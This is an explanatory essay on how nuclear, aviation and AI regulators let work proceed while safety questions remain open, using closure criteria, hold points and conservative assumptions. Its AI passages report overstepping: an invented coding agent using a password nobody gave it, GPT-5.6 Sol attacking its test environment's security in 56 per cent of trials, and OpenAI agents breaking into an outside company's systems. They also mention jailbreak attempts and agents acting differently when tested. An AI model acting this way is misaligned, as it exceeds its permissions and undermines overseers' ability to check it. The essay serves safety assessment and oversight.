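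Fermi 1 cannot settle the argument about momentum, because the Commission might have licensed the plant even if PRDC had spent nothing. The later case of the Byron plant in Illinois is more informative. In January 1984 an NRC licensing board refused the nearly finished plant an operating licence because it lacked confidence in the quality of contractors' work. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and by October the licensing board had approved the licence. Byron shows that a board could refuse a nearly complete plant, though the refusal lasted nine months. The new evidence may well have justified the change of mind, so Byron does not prove that Douglas was right either.

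### Operating with a problem that many plants share

Some safety questions, which the NRC calls generic issues, concern a whole type of reactor and take years to study. The NRC might license nothing for a long time if it waited for each study to finish before licensing any affected plant. But if it left every generic issue to the study, no individual review would ever have to address it, and people living near a plant who raised a real problem could simply be told that the NRC was studying it elsewhere.

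The NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board, an internal tribunal, dealt with this in November 1977, when it considered the application to build River Bend. It held that the staff's safety evaluation of each plant had to explain how every significant unresolved generic question related to that plant's eventual operation. A reader should be able to find this in the evaluation itself, without hunting through other documents. Four years later an NRC licensing chief, Schwencer (1981), in *Requests for Additional Information Regarding the Status of Unresolved Safety Issues*, sent River Bend's owner the key passage of the decision. It set out three considerations, any of which might justify a construction permit:

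- The problem has already been solved for the plant in question.
- There is a reasonable basis for expecting a satisfactory solution before the plant operates.
- The problem would not affect safety until the plant had run for several years, and if it were still unsolved by then, there would be other ways to prevent undue risk.

In 1978 the appeal board decided the case of North Anna, a Virginia plant at the operating stage. According to the transcript of a later NRC meeting, the board had reviewed the whole record on its own initiative, including generic issues that nobody had contested. When a plant is about to start up, the staff can no longer justify waiting by saying that they expect a solution before operation. The board therefore wanted the staff to explain why the plant could run with the general problem unsolved. The staff could show that the plant had its own fix or that a limit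 on how it operated removed the problem. They could also still argue that a problem would appear only late in the plant's life.

The NRC abolished the appeal board in 1991. The board's decisions can still be cited where they agree with later cases and rules, according to the NRC's *Staff Practice and Procedure Digest* (2000).

Schwencer's letter shows how staff put the two decisions into practice. For each relevant issue, he asked River Bend's owner for a summary of its research, the interim measures it had devised, and what it could do instead if the research did not produce the expected result. The last request is especially useful because an applicant who has a fallback before the results arrive has less reason to dispute unfavorable ones.

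The letter enclosed a worked example from Grand Gulf, a plant in Mississippi. In 1978 the NRC had reviewed more than 130 generic issues and designated 17 of them "unresolved safety issues", divided into 22 tasks. Nine tasks did not apply to Grand Gulf's type of reactor, and the staff had published resolutions for five more. That left eight, and the Commissioners had since added four issues. For 11 of the 12, staff found grounds for letting the plant operate before the NRC had resolved the issue. The exception concerned the forces on the plant's pool of cooling water when safety valves discharged steam into it. Staff had not finished reviewing it and withheld their conclusion until they had.

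One of the eleven was water hammer, a violent pulse of pressure in a pipe that can occur when steam suddenly collapses. More than 200 incidents had been reported at reactors since 1971. Most of the damage was minor, and none of the incidents had released radioactive material. Staff noted that over 100 actual or probable events had occurred in boiling water reactors, the type at Grand Gulf, without a major pipe failure. This record is only partly reassuring because, even if the events were independent and similar, 100 without a failure would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate of about 3 per cent per event. Staff therefore also had to rely on other evidence, such as what the pipes could withstand and what would happen if one broke.

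The test depends heavily on the staff's initial judgement. They treated a problem as generic only after deciding that it was not serious enough to require a shutdown or immediate licensing action while they studied it. They sometimes did act at once, as in 1975, when boiling water reactors had to run at reduced power because of wear in parts around the fuel. But if the initial judgement was wrong, the study would begin with plants still running despite a problem that needed immediate action.

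The other difficulty is the lack of a time limit. The NRC defined an unresolved safety issue as one involving conditions "not likely to be acceptable" over the lifetime of the affected plants. Such conditions might be tolerable for a few years but not for forty, and the definition set no date by which they had to be fixed. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of years of "obfuscation, and delay" over such issues and blamed the industry for being unwilling to make the necessary changes. The watchdog group had a clear point of view, but the weakness it complained about is real. Each plant's evaluation can give a sound reason to operate for now, and that permission can be renewed indefinitely.

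The NRC has since changed how it handles generic issues. Until 1999 it ranked them as high, medium, low or drop, partly by comparing the risk with the cost of a remedy. It now treats every issue that passes its initial screening as highly significant, and since 2015 it has handled them in three stages: screening, assessment and implementation. It also moved some of the work earlier. NRC's *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989) allowed a company to obtain one licence to build and operate a plant, as an alternative to the two-step route. Applicants for such a licence, or for approval of a standard design, can no longer just point to a study in progress. NRC's *Applicability of NUREG-0933 Issues to Operating and Future Reactor Plants* explains that they must propose technical solutions to the relevant unresolved safety issues and to other generic issues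 of medium or high priority.

### British hold points

ONR makes a similar distinction in Generic Design Assessment, but it assigns open matters to different stages and companies. When it finished its detailed assessments of two large reactors in 2011, it sorted the matters still open into two lists.

| | GDA issue | Assessment finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must deal with it | The reactor vendor | The company that later builds and operates the plant |
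| Why it is still open | The generic design has a significant gap | The answer depends on the site, the operator, detailed design or tests on the finished plant |
| What it holds up | Final acceptance of the design, and ONR's permission for construction that bears on nuclear safety | A later stage, such as pouring the first structural concrete or loading fuel |

ONR assigned each assessment finding a milestone by which the future operator should address it, so a question about foundations came due before one about commissioning tests. Once a company holds a site licence, ONR can enforce these milestones by requiring the company to get its consent before moving from one stage of construction or commissioning to the next.

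In December 2011, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gave interim acceptance to two reactor designs, the UK EPR from EDF and Areva and the AP1000 from Westinghouse. The EPR still had 31 unresolved Generic Design Assessment (GDA) issues, and the AP1000 had 51. One issue for each reactor covered lessons from the Fukushima accident, which had happened nine months earlier, too recently for any vendor to have finished working through them.

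EDF and Areva already had a project for their reactor, at Hinkley Point in Somerset. They closed all 31 issues in a year, and ONR gave final acceptance in December 2012. Westinghouse had no firm British customer, so it stopped work until 2014. It received final acceptance in March 2017, more than five years after the interim one. The difference in timing reflects the companies' commercial prospects more than the difficulty of the issues. An interim acceptance does not force a vendor to do anything, and the AP1000's 51 issues could remain unresolved for years without harm to the public because nobody could build the plant.

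Hinkley Point also shows why it matters which stage an issue holds up. ONR granted the site licence in November 2012, a few weeks before it gave the design final acceptance. The timing was less of a concern because the operator still needed ONR's separate permission to build the reactor.

ONR's current guidance, from 2024, also lets vendors stop earlier. GE Vernova Hitachi asked for only the first two of three steps for its BWRX-300, and the second ended in December 2025. ONR found no fundamental shortfall that would prevent the design from being used in Britain. But the company did not receive a design acceptance, interim or final, because only the third step can lead to one. Much of the detailed assessment would pass to whoever wants to build the reactor. A two-step review ends with fewer formal issues partly because ONR has looked less closely, so its list of open matters is not comparable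 with the lists from 2011.

### The argument for going ahead

These systems differ in their vocabulary and legal force, but their reasoning is much the same. Stated in full, it has four premises:

1. The question is bounded, so the reviewer knows roughly what is missing and what a bad answer would affect.
2. There is a route to an answer, and someone will follow it before a stated hold point.
3. The work allowed in the meantime is acceptably safe even if the answer turns out to be bad.
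4. The reviewer can still refuse permission at the hold point, and would do so.

If all four are true, an unresolved question risks the applicant's money and time but not the public's safety, and there is a good case for letting the work begin. If one is false, the others may not make up for it.

A reviewer cannot choose a hold point without some idea of what the answer to the open question might change. The cladding tests could affect the fuel, its temperature limits and the emergency cooling, so those parts of the plant need attention, while work on unaffected parts, such as the car park, can go ahead. Section 50.35 helps by requiring the applicant to describe the design and identify the features that depend on research. However, this covers only the questions someone has raised. Fermi 1's owners could have answered everything the Commission had asked in 1959 and still had a loose plate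 in the vessel. Reviewers can reduce this risk by letting operation begin gradually, since low power also limits the damage from problems nobody has thought of.

**A route to an answer.** Promising a study is easier than designing one whose result would settle the matter. The phrase "reasonably designed to resolve" rightly requires the reviewer to examine the method before anyone has results. How confident the reviewer must be of a favourable answer depends on the last premise, that a bad result will lead to refusal. If refusal is certain, the reviewer can reasonably let an applicant risk its own money on an experiment with an uncertain result. Brennan came close to this position when he emphasised that PRDC knew the risk it was taking by building. If refusal is doubtful, the reviewer needs much better grounds to expect success.

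**A safe interval.** This premise is easiest to defend during construction. A half-built reactor with no fuel can injure its workers, but it cannot melt down. An AI model, by contrast, may be dangerous before its developer releases it. The premise is harder to defend once a plant is running, which is why the North Anna board could not accept a solution that was still in progress. Staff then need a reason specific to the plant, and it should have a time limit. The fact that a problem will not appear for ten years is a good argument for granting a licence now, but a bad one for allowing further delay in year nine.

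**A real possibility of refusal**

The law can preserve a regulator's power to refuse, as the Court insisted, but it cannot remove the pressure to approve. That pressure grows with every year of construction. Refusing a finished plant would also affect more than the applicant, because a region may be counting on the electricity and the regulator would have to explain why it allowed construction. The Byron case suggests that a board can resist this pressure at least long enough to demand more evidence. It does not show what a regulator would do if the evidence stayed bad and the owner could not fix the problem.

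Humphrey's remedy, as Douglas understood it, was to settle safety before anyone spent the money. This would have removed most of the pressure, but it would have ruled out any plant that had to be built before the final safety evidence could be gathered. A less drastic remedy is to put hold points close together, so that the applicant never has too much to lose at any one of them, and to have the applicant accept the possible loss in writing beforehand. Fermi 1 had part of this arrangement. PRDC knew its permit was provisional, and it needed further approval for each increase in power. But the largest sum was at stake at one point, after the reactor was finished but before it was first licensed to operate, and the unions had expected the Commission to give way then.

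## Setting a closure criterion for each sub-issue

A closure criterion is the stated result that turns a conditional closure into a final one. A hold point stops work until the reviewer closes a named issue, so the parties need to know beforehand what would close it. "Satisfactory tests of the cladding" is too vague, because an applicant eager to load fuel and a cautious materials specialist could disagree about whether the same test report was satisfactory. "No sample breaks below the stated temperature" leaves much less room for disagreement.

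Nobody could write a criterion this definite for fuel safety as a whole. Reviewers need a criterion for each sub-issue because the question has to be narrow enough for one result to settle it.

### How finely to divide an issue

A single verdict on a broad issue can hide its weakest part. At Yucca Mountain, DOE had to estimate what would happen if a volcano erupted through the repository and carried waste into the air with its ash. NRC staff thought well of much of DOE's computer model of the ash plume, according to NRC's *Airborne Transport of Radionuclides*, a chapter of a 2002 status report. DOE had shown that the model could reasonably reproduce a real eruption, and most of its inputs had good support. Three inputs were much weaker:

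- DOE took its wind data from stations near the ground, although the plume would probably rise two to six kilometres, well above the hills that steer the wind at the surface.
- A ratio that governed how waste particles attached to ash came from an earlier paper, whose authors had picked the figure arbitrarily to illustrate their method.
- A setting that controlled how high the ash rose before leaving the plume ranged from 0.01 to 0.5 in DOE's safety calculations, but DOE had used 10 when it reproduced the real eruption.

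Because of the last discrepancy, the successful comparison with a real eruption supported a version of the model that DOE was not using for its safety calculations. DOE agreed to deal with all three problems. But the staff worded their conclusions about the data almost exactly like their conclusion about the model's general description, where they had found little wrong, so someone who read only the conclusions could not have told which area had the problems. In each case, the staff said that existing information and DOE's agreements were sufficient to expect the remaining information in time for an application.

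Dividing an issue too finely can hide how the parts affect one another. NRC and DOE staff argued about this in May 2003, according to NRC's *Technical Exchange on Risk Information* (2003). DOE wanted to settle about 20 of the 293 agreements without supplying the information it had promised. Its calculations showed that even extreme assumptions about certain parts of the repository model made little difference to the radiation dose. NRC staff encouraged such calculations but doubted that examining each uncertainty on its own would capture the "aggregate influence" of the agreements.

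One example is the drip shield, a titanium cover meant to keep water and falling rock off the waste containers. If a shield performs worse than expected, more water may reach the container. The container may also have to bear more weight and may corrode under different conditions. An analyst who changed only the water flow would miss the other effects.

DOE replied that if nine parts of the model were independent, the chance of all nine landing in the worst 5 per cent of their ranges was 0.05⁹, or about 2 in a trillion. The arithmetic is right but doesn't address the NRC's objection, as staff pointed out that inputs do not have to be extreme for their combined effect to matter. Nine errors that each raised the dose by half would together raise it about 38-fold if their effects multiplied. Many of the agreements also concerned whether the model itself was right, which is a separate question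 from how likely an extreme value is within a known range. The drip shield is also a reason to doubt that the parts are independent.

DOE promised to analyse the combined effects in the final model for its application and stopped trying to settle agreements about container corrosion this way. NRC staff could still ask for the original information.

One remedy is to give the interaction its own criterion. For the cladding, someone would rerun the fault calculation once the materials specialist and the fault analyst had both reported. The NRC made a similar change in fiscal year 2001, when, according to its *Resolution of Key Technical Issues for High-Level Waste Disposal*, staff replaced separate status reports on each key technical issue with one report that showed how the sub-issues were related.

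### What to write down

A usable conditional closure needs eight entries. The table fills them in for cladding at a plant that is already running, with invented figures.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Can cladding that has spent six years in the reactor survive the hottest anticipated fault? |
| Evidence owed | Heating tests on 20 irradiated samples, with the raw measurements |
| Result that closes it | Every sample holds at 50 degrees above the highest temperature calculated for any anticipated fault |
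| Result that reopens it | Any sample breaks at or below the calculated temperature, or a new calculation raises that temperature by more than 50 degrees |
| Owner | The operator's head of fuel supplies the results, and a named materials specialist at the regulator judges them |
| Date | Two years after the fuel enters the reactor |
| Interim measure | Operators remove fuel after three years, the longest period that existing tests cover |
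| Consequence of default | The issue becomes open again, and the three-year limit stays until the operator makes a new case |

The record needs separate entries for results that close the issue and results that reopen it, because some results do neither. A sample might break 20 degrees above the calculated temperature, which falls short of the promised margin but doesn't demonstrate a danger. The closure then stays conditional, the three-year limit remains, and the operator has to propose more tests or a shorter life for the fuel. If the record doesn't cover such results, the parties will have to argue about them after they know whom each answer favours.

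The date has to leave time for someone to review the evidence. NRC staff found that reviewing a Yucca Mountain agreement could take from about two months to a year, partly because they often had to ask DOE for more information. In the table, the results come a year before the fuel reaches its limit. If they came only a week before, the regulator would have to rush its review or make the operator unload fuel that might be sound.

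The kind of evidence that may come late also matters. In late 2003, the NRC told DOE that it should send only confirmatory information and analysis after its licence application. That allows a test to confirm a well-supported expectation, but not an experiment that could easily go either way.

Writing down the consequence of a missed deadline in advance avoids an argument later. An applicant who misses one will usually have a good explanation and ask for more time, and each extension may look reasonable by itself. The reviewer can still grant an extension, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime, so the delay has a downside for the applicant.

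### When a document is enough

Many of the Yucca Mountain agreements required a document without specifying what it had to show. In one, DOE had to demonstrate that the strength rule it used for the drip shield was at least as cautious as an analysis of how cracks grow in metal. DOE thought its method was appropriate and promised "additional justification" in the next revision of a design report, but the agreement set no test for how good that justification had to be.

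In March 2003, NRC staff asked DOE for six more specific pieces of information. According to NRC's *Review of U.S. Department of Energy's Key Technical Issue Agreement Response*, DOE satisfied the staff about which strength rule it would use and how it would control the composition of the containers' nickel alloy, but its other answers had gaps. For example, DOE estimated how well its metals resisted cracking by converting results from a simpler impact test, but it did not provide the justification for the conversion that staff had requested.

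Research at the NRC's contractor filled part of the gap. For the nickel alloy, the conversion gave lower values than direct measurement, so it was conservative. Published work found that it gave higher values for two titanium alloys used as substitutes for those in the drip shield, so it might overstate their resistance to cracking. Staff still expected one of the drip shield's alloys to bend before it broke if the manufacturer heat-treated it properly. The other might crack, depending on the size of its flaws. DOE intended to limit flaws during manufacture but had not yet determined what size mattered.

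NRC staff closed the agreement anyway. They considered the information enough to support submitting an application, and they expected DOE to supply the rest when it applied. That was reasonable for the NRC's limited purpose before licensing. A criterion that tested the result might have required the welded titanium to withstand the expected rockfall even with the largest flaw that inspectors could miss. DOE could not have met that criterion without establishing how large such a flaw could be.

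Delivery is a reasonable closure criterion when only a description is missing. If DOE has done a calculation but not written it up, a complete write-up closes the gap, provided someone has checked that it is complete. Delivery is a poor criterion for an experiment, because the issue would close even if the results were bad.

A criterion that tests results can also be flawed, because the required figure may turn out to measure the wrong thing, much as DOE's promised criticality calculation stopped being enough. The reviewer therefore needs a way to change a criterion. The reviewer should record the reason for the change and, where possible, make it before anyone knows the result. Otherwise an applicant who has just missed a target has an obvious motive to argue that the target was unsuitable.

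### Matching effort to risk

Writing eight entries and checking a result takes work, and some sub-issues deserve more of it than others. In *Final Staff Response to March 19, 2003, Staff Requirements Memorandum*, Travers (2003) told the NRC's Commissioners that staff had rated 41 of the Yucca Mountain agreements as high in risk significance because the missing information could significantly change the estimated risk. Staff rated another 92 as medium and 160 as low.

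Staff based the ranking on how much there was to learn as well as how much a component mattered. If the repository's tunnels collapsed and piled rock on the waste containers, the damage would depend on the amount of rock and the strength of the containers. The extent of the collapse was very uncertain, and the result could be anything from hardly any damage to extensive damage to most containers. Staff therefore ranked information about the collapse high, as NRC's *Baseline of Risk Insights* explains. They ranked information about the containers' strength low because engineers could work it out from standard principles and measurements. That information would matter only if DOE did the analysis incorrectly, which its quality problems made a real possibility.

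Staff rated technical difficulty separately from risk. They expected to spend up to two months of staff effort on an agreement of low difficulty, four on one of medium difficulty and six on one of high difficulty. DOE had yet to submit material for 31 of the 41 high-risk agreements, and staff expected 27 of those to be of medium or high difficulty. DOE had completed 55 of the 160 low-risk agreements and 20 of the 92 medium-risk ones, according to the NRC summary sent with the memo. A count of all completed agreements would therefore have overstated progress on the high-risk agreements.

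In NRC's *Risk Insights Baseline Report* (2004), staff ranked features of the repository and the processes that might affect it, and gave the calculations and uncertainties behind each ranking. They ranked each item by how much it could affect the integrity of the containers, the release of radioactive material from them, and the movement of that material through rock and the wider environment. Seven of the 39 items ranked high, 22 medium and ten low. The thin film that protects the containers from corrosion ranked high because its loss could affect many of them, while criticality ranked low.

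Staff said that sorting the items into three groups was partly a matter of judgement, and some rankings changed within a year. Between June 2003 and April 2004, the ranking for water seeping into the tunnels rose from medium to high, and the ranking for rock piling up on the containers fell from high to medium. A reviewer who closes a sub-issue after a light check should therefore record the ranking and its date, and re-examine the sub-issue if the ranking rises.

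Overlapping barriers can also make sub-issues look less important than they are. If either of two barriers would be enough to contain the waste, the failure of one makes little difference, so a study that varies one at a time may rank both as unimportant, even though losing both could be disastrous. NRC staff said they had taken multiple barriers into account, but anyone who ranks sub-issues separately can make this mistake.

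Aviation regulators rank open problems by the worst effect they could have. Engineers developing aircraft software and electronics write a "problem report" when something misbehaves or someone departs from the approved process. Some of these reports are still open when the regulator approves the product. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a common approach to them, which EASA published as *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) and the FAA as *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022). Neither document is mandatory, but a company that chooses another method must convince EASA that it is equally safe. EASA sets out four classes.

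| Class | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Significant | Problems that could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure, or affect compliance with operating rules |
| Functional | Problems that could affect how the product works, but with no more than a minor effect on safety |
| Process | Departures from the development process that cannot affect safety or function |
| Life-cycle data | Deficiencies in development records or other items that do not belong in a higher class |

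If a problem fits more than one class, the company must use the highest. It should fix a significant problem before approval unless it can show, through a mitigation or other justification, that the effect on safety is acceptable.

The rules are strict when a problem's effects are unknown. If engineers have not completely verified a requirement because of a lapse in their process, they may not classify the problem as "process". It belongs in a higher class because the untested part might affect safety. Similarly, an engine maker may regard a partial loss of thrust as minor, but the effect on the aircraft could be much worse. The maker must treat the problem as significant unless it can confirm that this effect is no more than minor. A company also may not rely on a safeguard that another company controls without validating it with that company.

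EASA separates "resolved" from "closed". A problem is resolved when engineers have corrected or fully mitigated it and verified the result, but it is closed only after a formal review confirms that the resolution works. The summary of open problems must list known relationships between them, which reduces the risk of judging each one alone. The summary need not include a date for a fix, because the company has to justify approval with the problem still present. In that respect, an open problem report is closer to an accepted doubt or a restriction on use than to a conditional closure.

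### An invented example: a coding agent

Suppose a company wants to use an AI coding agent, which edits software and runs commands without step-by-step instructions. The safety case claims that the agent takes an unauthorised action, such as using a password nobody gave it, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. The developer has run 598 test tasks without a failure and asks the reviewer to close the sub-issue conditionally while it runs more. The mathematics in this invented example applies to any pass-or-fail test.

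Let p be the probability that the agent takes an unauthorised action during a task. The chance that it completes one task without a failure is 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it completes n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs to run enough tasks that an agent with a failure rate of p would have no more than a 5 per cent chance of getting through them all:

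(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of tasks:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − p) is negative. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n is about 3/p. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this shortcut gives 3,000 tasks and the exact formula gives 2,995.

An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would complete 2,995 tests without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean that an agent that does so has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the target. To estimate that probability, the reviewer would also need a view, formed before the tests, of how likely the agent was to meet the target.

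A test that allows no failures will reject many good agents. If the criterion allows one failure, the developer has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This takes about 4,740 tasks. The table shows what the extra testing buys for an agent ten times better than the target requires.

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
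|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74 per cent |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 92 per cent |
| 2 | About 6,290 | 97 per cent |

The developer must choose a row before testing. Suppose it plans for 2,995 tasks, sees one failure and carries on to 4,740 in the hope of meeting the looser criterion. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent. If the developer can keep extending the test whenever the agent fails, the stated confidence soon means very little.

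The 598 tasks already completed without failure support a much weaker claim, a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200, on the failure rate. The developer needs another 2,397 tasks without failure to reach 2,995, which would take 30 days at 80 a day. If staff give the agent 6,000 real tasks during that month, a failure rate of 1 in 200 would mean 30 expected failures. The true rate may be far lower, and there may be no failures at all, but the evidence cannot yet rule out a rate that high. The reviewer should therefore not allow unrestricted use while the tests continue.

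One interim measure is to limit the agent to 1,200 tasks that month. If its failure rate were at the bound, it would then be expected to fail six times, as often as an agent that only just met the target would in 6,000 tasks. Another measure is to require a person to approve any command that uses a password or changes a live system. The reviewer should also ask whether six failures a month would be acceptable even after final closure. A target of 1 in 1,000 is wrong if one unauthorised action could destroy the company's records.

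Under the zero-failure plan, the sub-issue closes if none of the 2,995 test tasks involves an unauthorised action, and it reopens if one later occurs in testing or in real use. If the results have not arrived by the end of the month, the agent loses its access.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The tasks are independent.** If the developer runs 300 different tasks about ten times each and the agent always behaves the same way on the same task, there are really only 300 trials. The upper bound is then about 1 per cent, ten times the target.
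- **The test tasks resemble the real ones.** A clean record on small bug fixes says little about work on a live payment system.
- **The agent does not change.** A new model version, new tools or wider permissions could change the failure rate, so the developer would have to start counting again or show that the change did not matter.
- **The testers notice every failure.** If they catch only half of the unauthorised actions, the developer needs about 5,990 tasks without a detected failure to support the same claim.
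- **The agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use.** More trials do not help if it can tell the difference and acts on it.

The single figure for all tasks can also hide a weak part, as the overall verdict on the volcanic ash model did. If only 300 of the 2,995 clean tests gave the agent access to customer data, the bound for that kind of work is about 1 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the whole mixture. Separate criteria would expose this but require many more tests. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of ten kinds of task would take 29,950 clean tests, and even those might miss tasks that combine several kinds of work. The reviewer could instead ask for the full 2,995 where the agent can reach customer data or live systems, and accept a looser bound where a mistake is easy to notice and undo.

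## Conservative assumptions, restrictions and accepted doubts

An AI coding agent running under a conditional closure should lose its access if the promised test results never arrive, because the reviewer let it run only on the expectation that they would. A reviewer can also let work go ahead on terms that don't depend on further evidence.

| Choice | Why the work may go ahead | If no more information arrives |
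|---|---|---|
| Conditional closure | Someone has promised information that should settle the issue | The issue reopens |
| Conservative assumption | The safeguards would be enough even if the answer were bad | The safeguards stay |
| Restriction | The approval does not cover the part in doubt | That part stays unapproved |
| Accepted doubt | Someone has judged the remaining risk tolerable | Nothing changes |

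### Assuming the worst

A conservative assumption treats an unanswered question as if it had the worst plausible answer. If nobody knows how brittle old fuel cladding becomes, engineers can assume it is as weak as the weakest sample tested and set the temperature limit to match.

Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy links a model's capabilities to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASL). Earlier models were all released under ASL-2. ASL-3 adds stronger safeguards against theft of the model and against its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic did not yet know whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 when it released the model under that standard. Anthropic released the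 less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Anthropic called its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 proactive and noted that its policy allows a higher standard than a model is known to need. But the policy also requires the higher standard if the company has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had not determined this for Opus 4, so it could hardly have released the model under ASL-2. Its earlier decision to begin implementing ASL-3 was more voluntary, because its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

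The new safeguards included classifiers, which check requests and answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One of them, still preliminary at the time, limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the files are so large, this limit should give Anthropic time to notice a theft.

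Anthropic left open whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 and assumed that it had. It still had to evaluate the model to show that it had not reached the next threshold, and it had to show that the ASL-3 safeguards worked.

OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and run code for a user. It applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability even though it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the threshold, which was the ability to help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had set out its plans for stronger biological safeguards that June, as its models approached the threshold.

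Both companies needed these safeguards by the time they released a model, but some models may be dangerous before release. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires sufficient safeguards before a model with High capability is deployed. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires them during development.

OpenAI faced the second requirement in August 2026, when it concluded after a few days of tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, GPT-6 Astra. A model is Critical in this field if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. OpenAI's staff were already working with Astra by then. The company paused the internal work that did not meet stricter security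 requirements and monitored the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. If OpenAI had waited for a definite finding before tightening its controls, a Critical model would have spent more than three weeks under weaker controls.

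If no available safeguard is strong enough for the worst case, a developer who makes a conservative assumption must stop work or restrict the system. OpenAI paused certain large training runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter requirements, and restarted one of them on 28 August. Besides Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for the pause. In that incident, other OpenAI agents broke into an outside company's systems during a test.

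OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm (*Safety overview*, 2026). That conclusion is hard to check from the figures OpenAI had given two days earlier. In tests of attempts to trick the model into prohibited cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent, chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the calculation leaves out OpenAI's other layers of protection, such as classifiers and account monitoring. Still, it shows why a high refusal rate is not enough by itself when one success could do severe harm.

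OpenAI also had to guard against the model acting without permission. It gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI does not say in the announcement how many tests it ran, so readers cannot work out how high Astra's true rate might be.

Developers who abuse a conservative assumption typically adopt the cautious label without its consequences. A reader commenting on the post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was only treating as if it had, and wondered whether this distinction meant that the company had technically not broken an earlier commitment. A company that has promised to do something once a model crosses a threshold could postpone that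 duty indefinitely by calling every rating provisional. The remedy is for a provisional rating to trigger the same duties as a final one.

A company can also keep the rating but lower the requirements attached to it. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

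### Leaving the question out of the approval

A restriction narrows an approval to what the existing evidence supports. Most restrictions limit how people may use a system, but a reviewer can also approve a design while leaving named issues undecided.

The NRC did this when it certified NuScale's small reactor design in January 2023. A company that wants to build a certified design can rely on the certification when it applies for a licence, and opponents generally cannot reopen the matters it settles. Although the staff's 2020 report had no open items, the certification left three issues without final resolution:

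- the design of the radiation shielding walls in certain parts of the plant
- possible leakage from the containment through the system that monitors combustible gas
- whether the steam generator tubes would stay intact if the flow of water and steam inside them began to oscillate

The tubes matter because they separate the radioactive water that cools the core from the steam that drives the turbine.

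Anyone who applies to build the certified design must supply the missing information on all three. Unlike closed-pending at Yucca Mountain, the certification does not rely on anyone's promise to supply it. If nobody studies the oscillations, the question remains unresolved, and a future applicant cannot use the certification to avoid it.

No NuScale plant can run without steam generators, so the exclusion protects the public only because a later licence acts as a hold point. A restriction becomes an abuse when it excludes something the intended use depends on and no one will have to review it later. For example, a reviewer might approve a coding agent "except for its behaviour on live systems", and the developer might then sell it to companies for use on live systems. The approval would be accurate but useless to the buyers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier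 AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists warning questions for reviewers of cases that look too tidy, including "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?"

Narrowing the proposal can also be the right response to a bad case. In a trial of their method, Barrett and colleagues had a small team act out a decision at RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work beside people. The chief executive wanted to use a Google DeepMind model generally within the company. The team found serious defeaters that it could not remove, so it limited the proposed use to a coding agent for the product development team. It also designed more controls, but lacked evidence that they would work. The team then changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for better controls and more evidence. RobotCorp had enough evidence to make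 that decision, and approving the spending would not allow anyone to use the agent.

### Letting a doubt stand

Some defeaters remain after a reasonable amount of work. Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases, has explicit rules for when they may stay. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires people to have considered every credible doubt thoroughly enough to be confident that none of those remaining could change the decision, though it does not require certainty.

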